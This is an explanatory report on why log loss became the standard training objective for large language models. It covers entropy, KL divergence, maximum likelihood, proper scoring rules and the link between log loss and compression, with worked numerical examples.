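# Log loss as the training objective of large predictive models: why it became standard and what it selects for

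## What log loss measures

Log loss, or cross-entropy, scores a probabilistic forecast. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. The loss is small if the forecaster thought that outcome likely and large if the forecaster had nearly ruled it out. Developers first train almost every large language model, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting a neural network to reduce its average log loss over a very large body of text.

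### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A predictive model takes in data and returns a probability for each thing that could come next. A language model does this for text. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe an example model that, given the words "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

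The model works with tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives typical sizes of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for the list and 1 to 20 trillion tokens for the training text. In next-token prediction, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next, using only the tokens that came before. To write text with the model, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

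Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on a large body of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a little more probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The resulting base model continues documents, and it answers a question only to the extent that an answer is a likely continuation.

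Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. Jurafsky and Martin list instruction tuning, which uses example requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where a judge preferred one; and reinforcement learning, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning still minimises log loss, but on different text. The later steps mostly optimise some kind of reward.

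### From one token to a whole text

If a model gives probability q(x) to the token x that actually occurs, its log loss on that token is

−log q(x).

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. With logarithms to base 2, each halving of the probability adds 1 to the loss, so a token given a probability of 1/1,024 has a loss of 10. The loss has no upper limit and would be infinite at a probability of zero. Language models avoid that case because the softmax, the last step of their computation, gives every token at least some probability. The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. In the example above, "all" has a loss of 1.18 whether the remaining 0.56 of the probability is on "the" and "your" or on "refrigerator".

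The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon (1948) credited to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The natural logarithm gives nats, which Shannon called natural units. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Deep-learning software mostly uses nats.

For a text of T tokens, the log loss is the average over positions:

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

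The bar means "given". At every position the model receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own best guess would have been wrong.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three successive tokens of a short string.

| | Probability | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Third token | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
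| Whole string | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| Average per token | | 1.11 | 0.77 |

The row for the whole string comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

q(x_1, …, x_T) = q(x_1) · q(x_2 | x_1) · … · q(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1}).

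Here that is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the three token losses add up to 3.32 bits, which is also what −log₂ 0.1 comes to. This is an exact identity, and it holds for a string of any length. A network that only ever predicts one token at a time therefore also defines a probability for every possible document, and lowering its average loss on a text is the same thing as raising the probability of that whole text. (Statisticians know the second description as maximum likelihood.)

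Using logarithms also prevents numerical underflow. A text of 1,000 tokens at 1.11 bits each has a probability of about 10⁻³³³, which is below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent, but its total loss is only 1,107 bits. Jurafsky and Martin note that programs always store and combine language-model probabilities as logarithms for this reason.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. For the three-token string, it is 2 to the power 1.11, or about 2.15, and calculating it from the loss in nats gives the same figure. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices, here about 2.15 per token. A model that gives red, blue and green a third each has a perplexity of 3 on any string of those colours. In Jurafsky and Martin's variant, a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity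 of only 1.89 on "red red red red blue", although three colours are still possible.

Three simple word-counting models, fitted to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million other words, show how much context helps. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 (9.9 bits per word), the one that used the previous word had 170 (7.4 bits), and the one that used the previous two words had 109 (6.8 bits).

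Per-token figures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose another model also gave the three-token string a probability of 0.1, but its tokenizer split the string into six tokens. Its perplexity would be 1.47 instead of 2.15, even though it predicted the string equally well. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers therefore usually divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes.

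### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Even a perfect forecaster has a positive loss when the outcome is uncertain. Write p(x) for the true probability of each outcome. The entropy of p is the average log loss of a forecaster who states p itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Shannon showed that the entropy formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions he thought reasonable for a measure of uncertainty: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it stays consistent when one choice is split into two successive ones. He did not rely much on this theorem, and wrote that the real justification for the definition would lie in its implications. For a race among eight equally matched horses, the entropy is 3 bits. It falls to 2 bits if the horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and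 1/64 for each of the other four.

Now let the forecaster state some other distribution q while the outcomes keep following p. The average log loss is then the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x).

A model's log loss on a long text is an estimate of this quantity, which is why most writers use the two names interchangeably. To see what it consists of, replace log q(x) by log p(x) − log [p(x)/q(x)], which changes nothing, and separate the two sums:

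H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The second term, D(p‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra average loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1. In nats, the KL divergence with its sign reversed is Σ p ln(q/p), which is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, and this difference is at most zero.

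If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, each toss has a loss of 1 bit however it lands, so the cross-entropy is 1 bit. This is the sum of the coin's entropy, 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, and the KL divergence, 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bits. A forecast of 70% would eliminate the KL divergence and reduce the average loss to its minimum of 0.881 bits. A forecast of 90% would be worse than 50%, with an average loss of 1.10 bits, because each tails would then have a loss of 3.32 bits.

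The same decomposition holds for language models, with the distribution of training text as p and the model as q. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states as a theorem that minimising the expected next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, since the entropy of the data does not depend on the model's parameters. The direction matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. For a fair coin and a forecast of 70%, it is 0.126 bits from the coin to the forecast and 0.119 bits from the forecast to the coin. Because the average is over the data, a model incurs a large loss when it gives almost no probability to something that occurs.

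### The part that training cannot remove

Training can shrink only the KL term. After "She rolled the die and got a", the best possible predictor still has a loss of about 2.6 bits, because six numbers are equally likely given the text. The entropy term is usually called the irreducible loss, as in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to particle physics. It is irreducible only for a given amount of context. Shannon proved that knowing one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another, so a model that can use more of the preceding text may have a lower irreducible loss.

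The floor also applies to fresh text from the source, but a model's loss can fall below it on the training text. A model reaches the lowest possible training loss by predicting the frequencies with which each token followed each context in the training data, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls the empirical next-token distribution. Most long contexts occur only once in that data, so these frequencies put probability 1 on a single continuation. A network that matched them would have memorised its corpus, so researchers measure loss on held-out text. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) found that training the loss on each token towards its estimated entropy, but not below it, produced models that did better on new text than training that took no account of entropy.

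Nobody knows where the floor is for real text. There may be no single figure, because language changes over time and the "true distribution" of text is an idealisation. The oldest estimates come from experiments in which people guess the next letter. Shannon's experiments gave about 1 bit per character for English, compared with a maximum of 4.75 for 26 letters and a space. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports 1.20 bits for Ukrainian, and an earlier online experiment by Ren and colleagues gave 1.22 for English. Some participants in both experiments cheated or were inattentive, and finer measurement would probably lower both numbers.

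Language models give comparable values. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran the Llama-3.3-70B model over 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. This is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, at three to four characters per token. But every such measurement includes the model's KL divergence, so it is only an upper bound on the entropy.

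The bound is probably still some way off. Shannon took his results to mean that the uncertainty per character levels out after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On general web text the loss kept falling slowly over the whole range, while on poetry it seemed to approach a plateau. They consider their web-text results consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character tends to zero as the context grows, though the data don't establish it.

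*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how uncertain the irreducible share of the loss is for strong recent models. The lowest loss it reports with 512 bytes of context is 0.638 bits per byte, from Moonshot AI's base model Kimi-K2-Base. Extrapolating from the losses of released models suggests an irreducible loss of 0.593, and the analysis tries assumed values from 0.593 to 0.638. About 7% of Kimi's loss is still removable if the true value is 0.593, and none is if it is 0.638. Badger and Neligeorge think it is currently computationally infeasible to estimate entropy accurately with ordinary next-token models.

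Developers can still tell which of two models is closer to the distribution of the text without knowing how far either is from it, because the text's entropy adds the same amount to both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, from another Chinese developer, has a loss of 0.682 under the same settings, so its KL divergence from the source of that text is about 0.044 bits per byte larger than Kimi's.

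Log loss measures how closely a model's predictions match a distribution of text, which is an odd objective for a system that people want to answer questions, write software and tell the truth. Predictions can be scored in other ways, such as by the share of tokens guessed correctly. This report explains why log loss became the standard and what minimizing it produces.

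## Why the logarithm: likelihood and honest forecasts

Minimising average log loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which has been a standard way of fitting statistical models for about a century. Statisticians justify it by the quality of the estimates it gives. People who grade forecasts, such as meteorologists and examiners, have a separate argument: they want a score that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their probabilities. Both arguments lead to the logarithm, but they depend on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

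### Maximum likelihood

The British statistician Ronald Fisher gave the method its name and its first general theory. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability of the observed data if that value were true. The method is to choose the value with the greatest likelihood.

Take n independent observations and a model that gives observation x the probability q_θ(x), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of all the data is the product of the n separate probabilities. A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the θ that maximises the product also maximises

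log q_θ(x_1) + log q_θ(x_2) + … + log q_θ(x_n),

which is the quantity Fisher told his readers to maximise. Dividing by n and reversing the sign gives the average log loss, and the largest value becomes the smallest. The two procedures therefore pick the same θ, with no approximation. The tokens of a text are not independent, but the same reasoning applies, because the chain rule also gives a text's probability as a product.

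Fisher worked through the case of x successes and y failures in n trials. If p is the probability of success, the sum of logarithms is x log p + y log(1 − p). Its derivative, x/p − y/(1 − p), is zero at p = x/n, so seven heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 0.7. According to Stigler's *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007), Joseph-Louis Lagrange had already found in 1769 that, for any number of outcomes, the probabilities that make the data most probable are the observed relative frequencies. A language model therefore reaches its lowest possible training loss when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens followed each context in the training data.

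Least squares is another special case, in which a model predicts a number and its errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. The negative logarithm of the bell curve is the squared error, apart from a constant factor and an added constant, so minimising log loss means minimising squared error. Gauss arrived at least squares by this route in 1809, and justified it by assuming that all values of the unknown quantity were equally likely beforehand. Fisher objected that this assumption depends on how one writes the unknown. If all values of a probability p are equally likely, then the values of the angle whose sine is 2p − 1 are not. A statistician who starts from the angle therefore reaches a different conclusion from the same data, even though the maximum of the likelihood is in the same place.

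### What the classical theory needs

Without Gauss's assumption, Fisher needed another reason to trust the method, so he looked at how estimates behave over many samples. In modern terms, an estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. It is efficient if, in large samples, its random error is as small as that of any competing method. A less efficient method needs more data for the same accuracy. For example, two common estimates of a bell curve's width use the average absolute deviation and the average squared deviation. Both are consistent, but Fisher noted that the first needs 14% more observations to be as accurate as the second.

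Fisher claimed in an abstract printed in *Nature* in November 1921 that maximum likelihood always extracted all the relevant information from a sample. By the time the full paper appeared he was less sure, and wrote that he was not satisfied with the rigour of any proof he could offer. In 1925 he settled on a narrower claim about efficiency. Stigler thinks Fisher's proofs are defensible under conditions that Fisher left implicit, which later mathematicians spent decades making explicit.

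The usual theorems about maximum likelihood assume that the model can represent the true distribution, that different parameter values give different distributions, that the likelihood varies smoothly, and that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Maximum likelihood can fail when these assumptions don't hold. In an example that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948, someone measures each of many objects twice with the same instrument and wants to know the variance of its errors. Each new object adds two measurements, but also an unknown true value. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance converges to half the correct figure, because each fitted value absorbs part of the error in its own two measurements. In a mixture of two bell curves, the likelihood goes to infinity if one curve is centered on a single observation and its width shrinks to zero, although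 the fit is useless.

Large neural networks violate most of these conditions. Developers add parameters as they add data. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, so there is no unique true setting of the parameters to converge to. Nobody supposes that some setting reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. Training also stops well before the likelihood reaches its maximum. Stigler does not discuss neural networks, but he considers the Neyman–Scott example a warning about models with too little data for each parameter.

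A lower loss on fresh text still means that the model's predictions have a smaller KL divergence from the source, whatever the parameters are. This weaker claim is useful, but it assumes that KL divergence is the right measure of closeness. Stigler concludes that maximum likelihood has repeatedly worked where no theorem could justify it, and that nobody understands its limits well enough to guarantee that it is safe in complex problems.

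### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns a number, here a loss, to a forecast once the outcome is known. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are p may announce any q. The rule is proper if announcing p gives the lowest expected loss, calculated under p, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea and the log score to a 1952 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

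Some natural scores fail this test. Suppose the loss is one minus the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 60% chance and announces a probability r expects a loss of 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the best strategy is to claim certainty. Scoring by the share of correct guesses is proper but not strictly proper, because this forecaster does equally well by announcing 51% or 99%. Training a language model only to maximize the share of tokens it guesses correctly would reward picking the most likely token, but not giving accurate probabilities.

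The log score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who believes the distribution p minimizes expected loss only by announcing p. The expected log loss of announcing q is H(p) + D(p‖q). The forecast cannot affect the entropy H(p), and the KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, because ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1.

Two other strictly proper scores have long been in use. If outcome j occurs, the Brier or quadratic score is the squared distance between the forecast and a forecast that was certain of j:

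(1 − q_j)² + Σ_{i≠j} q_i².

Its expected value is Σ(q_i − p_i)² + 1 − Σp_i², which is clearly lowest at q = p. The spherical score, written as a loss, is

1 − q_j / √(Σ q_i²).

Here the expected reward is the length of the vector p times the cosine of the angle between p and q, which is largest when p and q point the same way. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every bounded, strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many more.

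Every strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that fitting a model by optimising any of them will normally give estimates that approach the true parameters as the data grow. Maximum likelihood is the case where the score is logarithmic. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) write in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that estimates from the other scores are typically consistent but not necessarily efficient, though some may be more robust. The classical case for the logarithm over other scores therefore depends mostly on efficiency, a result that assumes the model family includes the true distribution.

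### Why only the logarithm is local

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Log loss is local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not because they also use the probabilities given to the other outcomes. With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only proper local rule, apart from a change of scale and an added term that depends only on the outcome.

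To see why, let f_i(q_i) be the loss when outcome i occurs, so that the expected loss is Σ p_i f_i(q_i). Suppose honesty is optimal, and start from the honest forecast q = p. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome j to outcome i changes the expected loss by about

ε [p_i f_i′(p_i) − p_j f_j′(p_j)].

At an optimum this must be zero, or moving probability in one direction or the other would help. Hence p_i f_i′(p_i) = p_j f_j′(p_j) for every pair of outcomes. Now hold p_1 fixed and vary p_2, letting a third outcome make up the difference. The quantity for outcome 1 does not change, so the quantity for outcome 2 cannot change either. It is a constant, −c, whatever p_2 is. The same holds for every outcome, so

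f_i′(q) = −c/q, and therefore f_i(q) = −c ln q + b_i.

The constant c sets the unit. The term b_i adds the same amount whatever the forecast was, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best.

The argument works only with three or more outcomes. With two, the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other, so every score is trivially local. The Brier score is then both local and proper, as the log score is.

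Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published this result in 1966, in work on tests where students assign probabilities to the possible answers. José Bernardo extended it in 1979 to forecasts of continuous quantities and included the outcome-dependent term. Both proofs assume that the score is smooth. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) showed that this assumption is unnecessary, because smoothness follows if the loss falls as the probability rises and honesty is strictly optimal. Parry and colleagues found other proper rules for continuous quantities by letting the score also depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast at the outcome.

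Whether a score should be local is a separate question. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers two forecasts for a football match. One gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, and the other gives 55%, 45% and zero. If Brazil wins, the second forecast has the worse Brier score (0.405 against 0.38), which MacKay finds rather unfair because it gave the result more probability. The first scores better because it spread the remaining probability more evenly.

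McCutcheon illustrates the complaint with a coin toss that is followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her forecast for a die that wasn't rolled. Local scores also fit the way Bayes' theorem treats evidence. It shifts belief between competing theories according to the probability each gave to what happened, and only a local score always ranks the theories by that probability.

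Weather forecasters have argued against local scores. Gneiting and Raftery note that a local score gives no credit for a near miss, such as a high probability on a temperature one degree from the actual one, and they describe proper scores that do. The same objection applies to text, where a model gets no credit for expecting "large" when the next word is "big". I do not think either side has a decisive argument, and in ordinary use the choice of score may matter little. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) rescored five years of a Stanford University exam in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlations between total scores under the three rules were all above 0.99.

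### Scoring a whole text

Locality has a practical advantage when the number of possible outcomes is enormous. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The Brier and spherical scores of a forecast over whole texts both require summing the squared probabilities of all of them. Log loss requires only the probability of the text that occurred, which the chain rule gives as a product of 1,000 numbers. McCutcheon gives the example of a knockout tournament of 64 competitors, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. The log score can be computed from the probabilities a forecaster gives for each of the 63 matches as the tournament proceeds.

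A training program can still use the other scores for language models by applying them to one token at a time. The softmax has already calculated all 50,000 probabilities at each position, so adding up their squares takes little extra compute. The total over positions is still strictly proper, meaning that expected loss is lowest only when the model gives the true next-token probabilities in every context that can occur. Researchers have trained language models this way.

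Unlike log loss, the Brier score can rank two forecasters one way when it scores events separately and the other way when it scores them jointly. In an example from McCutcheon, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, while another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the two cities as independent, and it rains in both.

| | Forecasts of 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecasts of 1/3 and 4/5 |
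|---|---|---|
| Brier score, cities scored separately and added | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Brier score, four joint outcomes | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Log loss in bits, either way | 2.00 | 1.91 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score city by city and the worse one on the joint outcomes. Tokenizers cause the same problem. Two models could define the same distribution over texts, and so have the same total log loss, but have different token-by-token Brier scores because one splits words into more pieces. This makes log loss convenient for measuring and comparing models, which is a weaker claim than that no other score can be computed.

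### Very small probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten, the best-known critic of the log score, proved in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) that four properties he considered desirable single out the Brier score. He acknowledged the log score's connection with maximum likelihood but did not recommend the score, partly because the loss is infinite when an event given zero probability happens. He called this "an unforgivable sin", even when the event was very unlikely. He also called the score hypersensitive, because two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in ordinary distance yet differ in expected log loss by any amount. He argued that researchers usually have no good grounds for calling an event's probability 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, and that the comparison of two theories should not depend on that choice.

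McCutcheon accepts the infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. Someone who really held a probability of zero would accept unlimited bets against the event, and MacKay compares the case to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and loses it all. For probabilities above zero, the penalty grows slowly as the probability shrinks, so an outcome given one chance in a trillion has a loss of only about 40 bits. Shuford and his colleagues had thought the logarithmic score impractical because no teacher can give a mark of minus infinity, but the Stanford exam that Bickel studied used it.

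To examine hypersensitivity, McCutcheon considers a coin that can land heads, tails or some other way, such as on its edge. If the true probability of "other" is 10⁻⁵ and a forecaster says 10⁻⁵⁰, the expected extra loss is only about 0.0015 bits per toss, because the event is so rare. The extra loss becomes large only for absurd forecasts, such as 10 to the power of minus one billion, where it would be about 33,000 bits per toss. Where tiny probabilities are unavoidable, as with a particular text or tournament outcome, they are usually products of many moderate probabilities, each of which has good grounds.

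Selten's remaining complaint is that log loss is asymmetric. He wanted the expected penalty for believing q when p is true to equal the penalty for believing p when q is true, which holds for the Brier score but not for KL divergence. McCutcheon replies with an example in which two forecasters make mirror-image mistakes about two independent events. One forecasts 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4, and the other forecasts 1/4 when the true probability is 1/2. Their Brier penalties are equal. Each then adds a correct forecast of the other's event. When the Brier score is computed over the four joint outcomes, their penalties differ, although neither has made a new mistake. Under log loss, adding a correct forecast of an independent event leaves the penalty unchanged.

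I find these replies convincing for forecasters who can state whatever they believe, but less so for training, where the model has limited capacity and the corpus contains typing errors and garbled text. The Brier score caps the loss on any single token at 2. Log loss has no cap, so a few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability can contribute heavily to the average, and training will use some of the model's capacity to raise their probability.

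### When no available model is right

Under any proper score, the truth has the lowest expected loss, but two proper scores can rank two wrong models differently. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, studied networks with a single output between 0 and 1. Squared error and cross-entropy both lead a sufficiently powerful network to the true probabilities. A weaker network gets as close to them as it can, as measured by the loss it is trained on.

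For log loss the measure is KL divergence, which penalises missing probability much more than misplaced probability. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only available models are these:

| Model | Average log loss | Share of samples that never occur in reality |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 3.34 bits | 1% |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.58 bits | 33% |

The uniform model has a much lower log loss, although a third of what it generates is impossible. The other model almost never generates anything impossible, but it gives a probability of 0.01 to something that happens half the time, and each occurrence has a loss of 6.64 bits. Putting probability on impossible outcomes adds comparatively little loss. If a model puts a share w of its probability on them and divides the rest correctly, its extra loss is −log₂(1 − w), which is 0.58 bits for a third and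 1 bit for a half. If a model gives a real outcome zero probability, its loss is infinite.

The uniform model also has the better Brier and spherical scores in this example, so the example does not show how log loss differs from those scores. The difference appears when the neglected outcome is rare. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.95, 0.05 and 0. A narrow model assigns nearly all the probability to the first outcome, one in a million to the second, and zero to the third. A broad model assigns them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The narrow model has a much better Brier score (0.10 against 0.28) and a better spherical score, but the broad model has the better log loss (0.82 bits against 1.00).

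Errors of equal size can have different losses. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared forecasts of two-outcome events that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same expected Brier score. The more cautious 0.6 has the lower expected log loss (0.912 against 0.922 bits), while the spherical score favours the more confident 0.8. Machete proved that, for all such pairs, log loss favours the forecast with higher entropy and the spherical score favours the one with lower entropy.

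A forecaster who must allow for rare events has reason to want the broad model, but someone who wants to generate plausible examples may not. In the case with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, one in five samples from the broad model is an outcome that never occurs. The narrow model produces the common outcome almost every time and practically never the rare one.

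## Log loss as compression

A sender can use a model to compress any text to almost exactly as many bits as the model's total log loss on it, and a receiver with an identical copy of the model can restore the text perfectly. Unlike the classical theory of maximum likelihood, this result does not require the text to come from a true distribution.

### Code lengths

A code replaces each outcome with a string of bits, its codeword. For the receiver to know where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another. Shorter codewords therefore rule out more of the possible bit strings. If "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of them. A codeword of ℓ bits uses up a share of 2^−ℓ, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

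A codeword of ℓ bits corresponds to a probability q = 2^−ℓ, so choosing code lengths amounts to making a forecast. The length of each codeword is −log₂ q. If the outcomes follow p, the average length is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when q = p. Shannon showed in 1948 that the ideal length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits and that no code has an average length below the entropy.

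In the horse race with win probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four horses, the ideal codewords are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and four six-bit strings starting with 1111. They average 2 bits per race, which is the entropy. If the horses were equally matched, the same code would average 4.25 bits instead of the 3 bits that suffice, and the extra 1.25 bits are the KL divergence.

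The horses' chances are all powers of one half, so the ideal lengths are whole numbers. A token with a probability of 0.8 has an ideal length of 0.32 bits, but no codeword is shorter than 1 bit. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole text as a single codeword.

### Arithmetic coding step by step

Arithmetic coding assigns every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the text's probability under the model. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the interval. For example, a model with only three tokens, A, B and C, might give the successive tokens of the text ABA probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

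The model first gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8 and C from 0.8 to 1. The text begins with A, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5. After A, the model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.25 and C 0.15, and the encoder divides the kept interval in these proportions. The next symbol is B, so the encoder keeps B's part, from 0.3 to 0.425. After AB, the model gives A a probability of 0.8, so A's part runs from 0.3 to 0.4.

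| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | A | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.425 | 0.125 |
| AB | A | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each step multiplies the width by the probability of the token, so the final width is the probability of the whole text, 0.1. The encoder then looks for a short binary number. Each bit selects the lower or upper half of the remaining range, so 0 means 0 to 0.5, 01 means 0.25 to 0.5, 010 means 0.25 to 0.375, and 0101 means 0.3125 to 0.375. This last range lies within 0.3 to 0.4, so the file is 0101. The file is 4 bits long, while the log loss is 3.32 bits.

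To decode the file, the receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The number 0.3125 falls in A's part of the first division, so the text starts with A. The receiver gives A to the model, divides again, and finds the number in B's part. After one more division, the number is in A's part, so the decoded text is ABA. The receiver stops there if it knows the length of the text, or if the text ends with a special end token.

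The rounding at the end adds less than 2 bits, however long the text is. A 1,000-token text with a total loss of 1,107 bits therefore takes at most about 1,109 bits to encode.

Decoding fails if the two copies of the model differ at all. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting to Decompress*, note that even changing how many pieces of text a graphics processor handles at once can slightly alter the probabilities. They found that language models compress Wikipedia text to less than half the size that ordinary compressors reach, but need so much computation that the storage savings would take 120 years to pay for the switch. For now, compressing text with language models is mainly a way to measure the models.

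### Text models on images and sound

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) made the best-known such measurement in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on text, to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and turned each byte of image or sound into a text character, so the model received each picture as a string of apparently meaningless characters. They had only half as many characters as there are byte values, so they removed one bit from each byte, stored it separately and counted it in the file size.

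The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, without counting the models' parameters. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound, while gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors. The small network has 3.2 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia.

| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG | FLAC | Small network | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3 | 23.0 | 42.9 | 89.5 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
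| Images | 70.7 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 215.8 | 48.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 228.2 | 21.0 |
| Random bytes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107.8 | 224.0 | 100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla's results as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but its results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. Chinchilla did better than PNG and FLAC by either set of figures.

Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed, so it could adapt to pictures only by picking up patterns from the earlier characters of each piece. Its compression improved further into each piece. The small network more than doubled the size of images and speech. The result is good evidence that large text models learn to continue many kinds of patterns, but the specialised formats were not hard to beat here, since LZMA2, which is not designed for pictures or sound, slightly outperformed both formats. A Chinchilla model with 1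 billion parameters compressed images to only 62.2% of their original size, which is worse than PNG.

These figures assume that the receiver already has the model. If the model's size didn't count, anyone could build the text into the model, give the text a probability of 1 and send an empty file. The minimum description length principle, a method of choosing between statistical models, therefore adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data encoded with it. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it raises the compressed size to about 14,000% of the original for all three kinds of data. With its own size included, the small network still compresses Wikipedia to 17.7% of the original, better than LZMA2.

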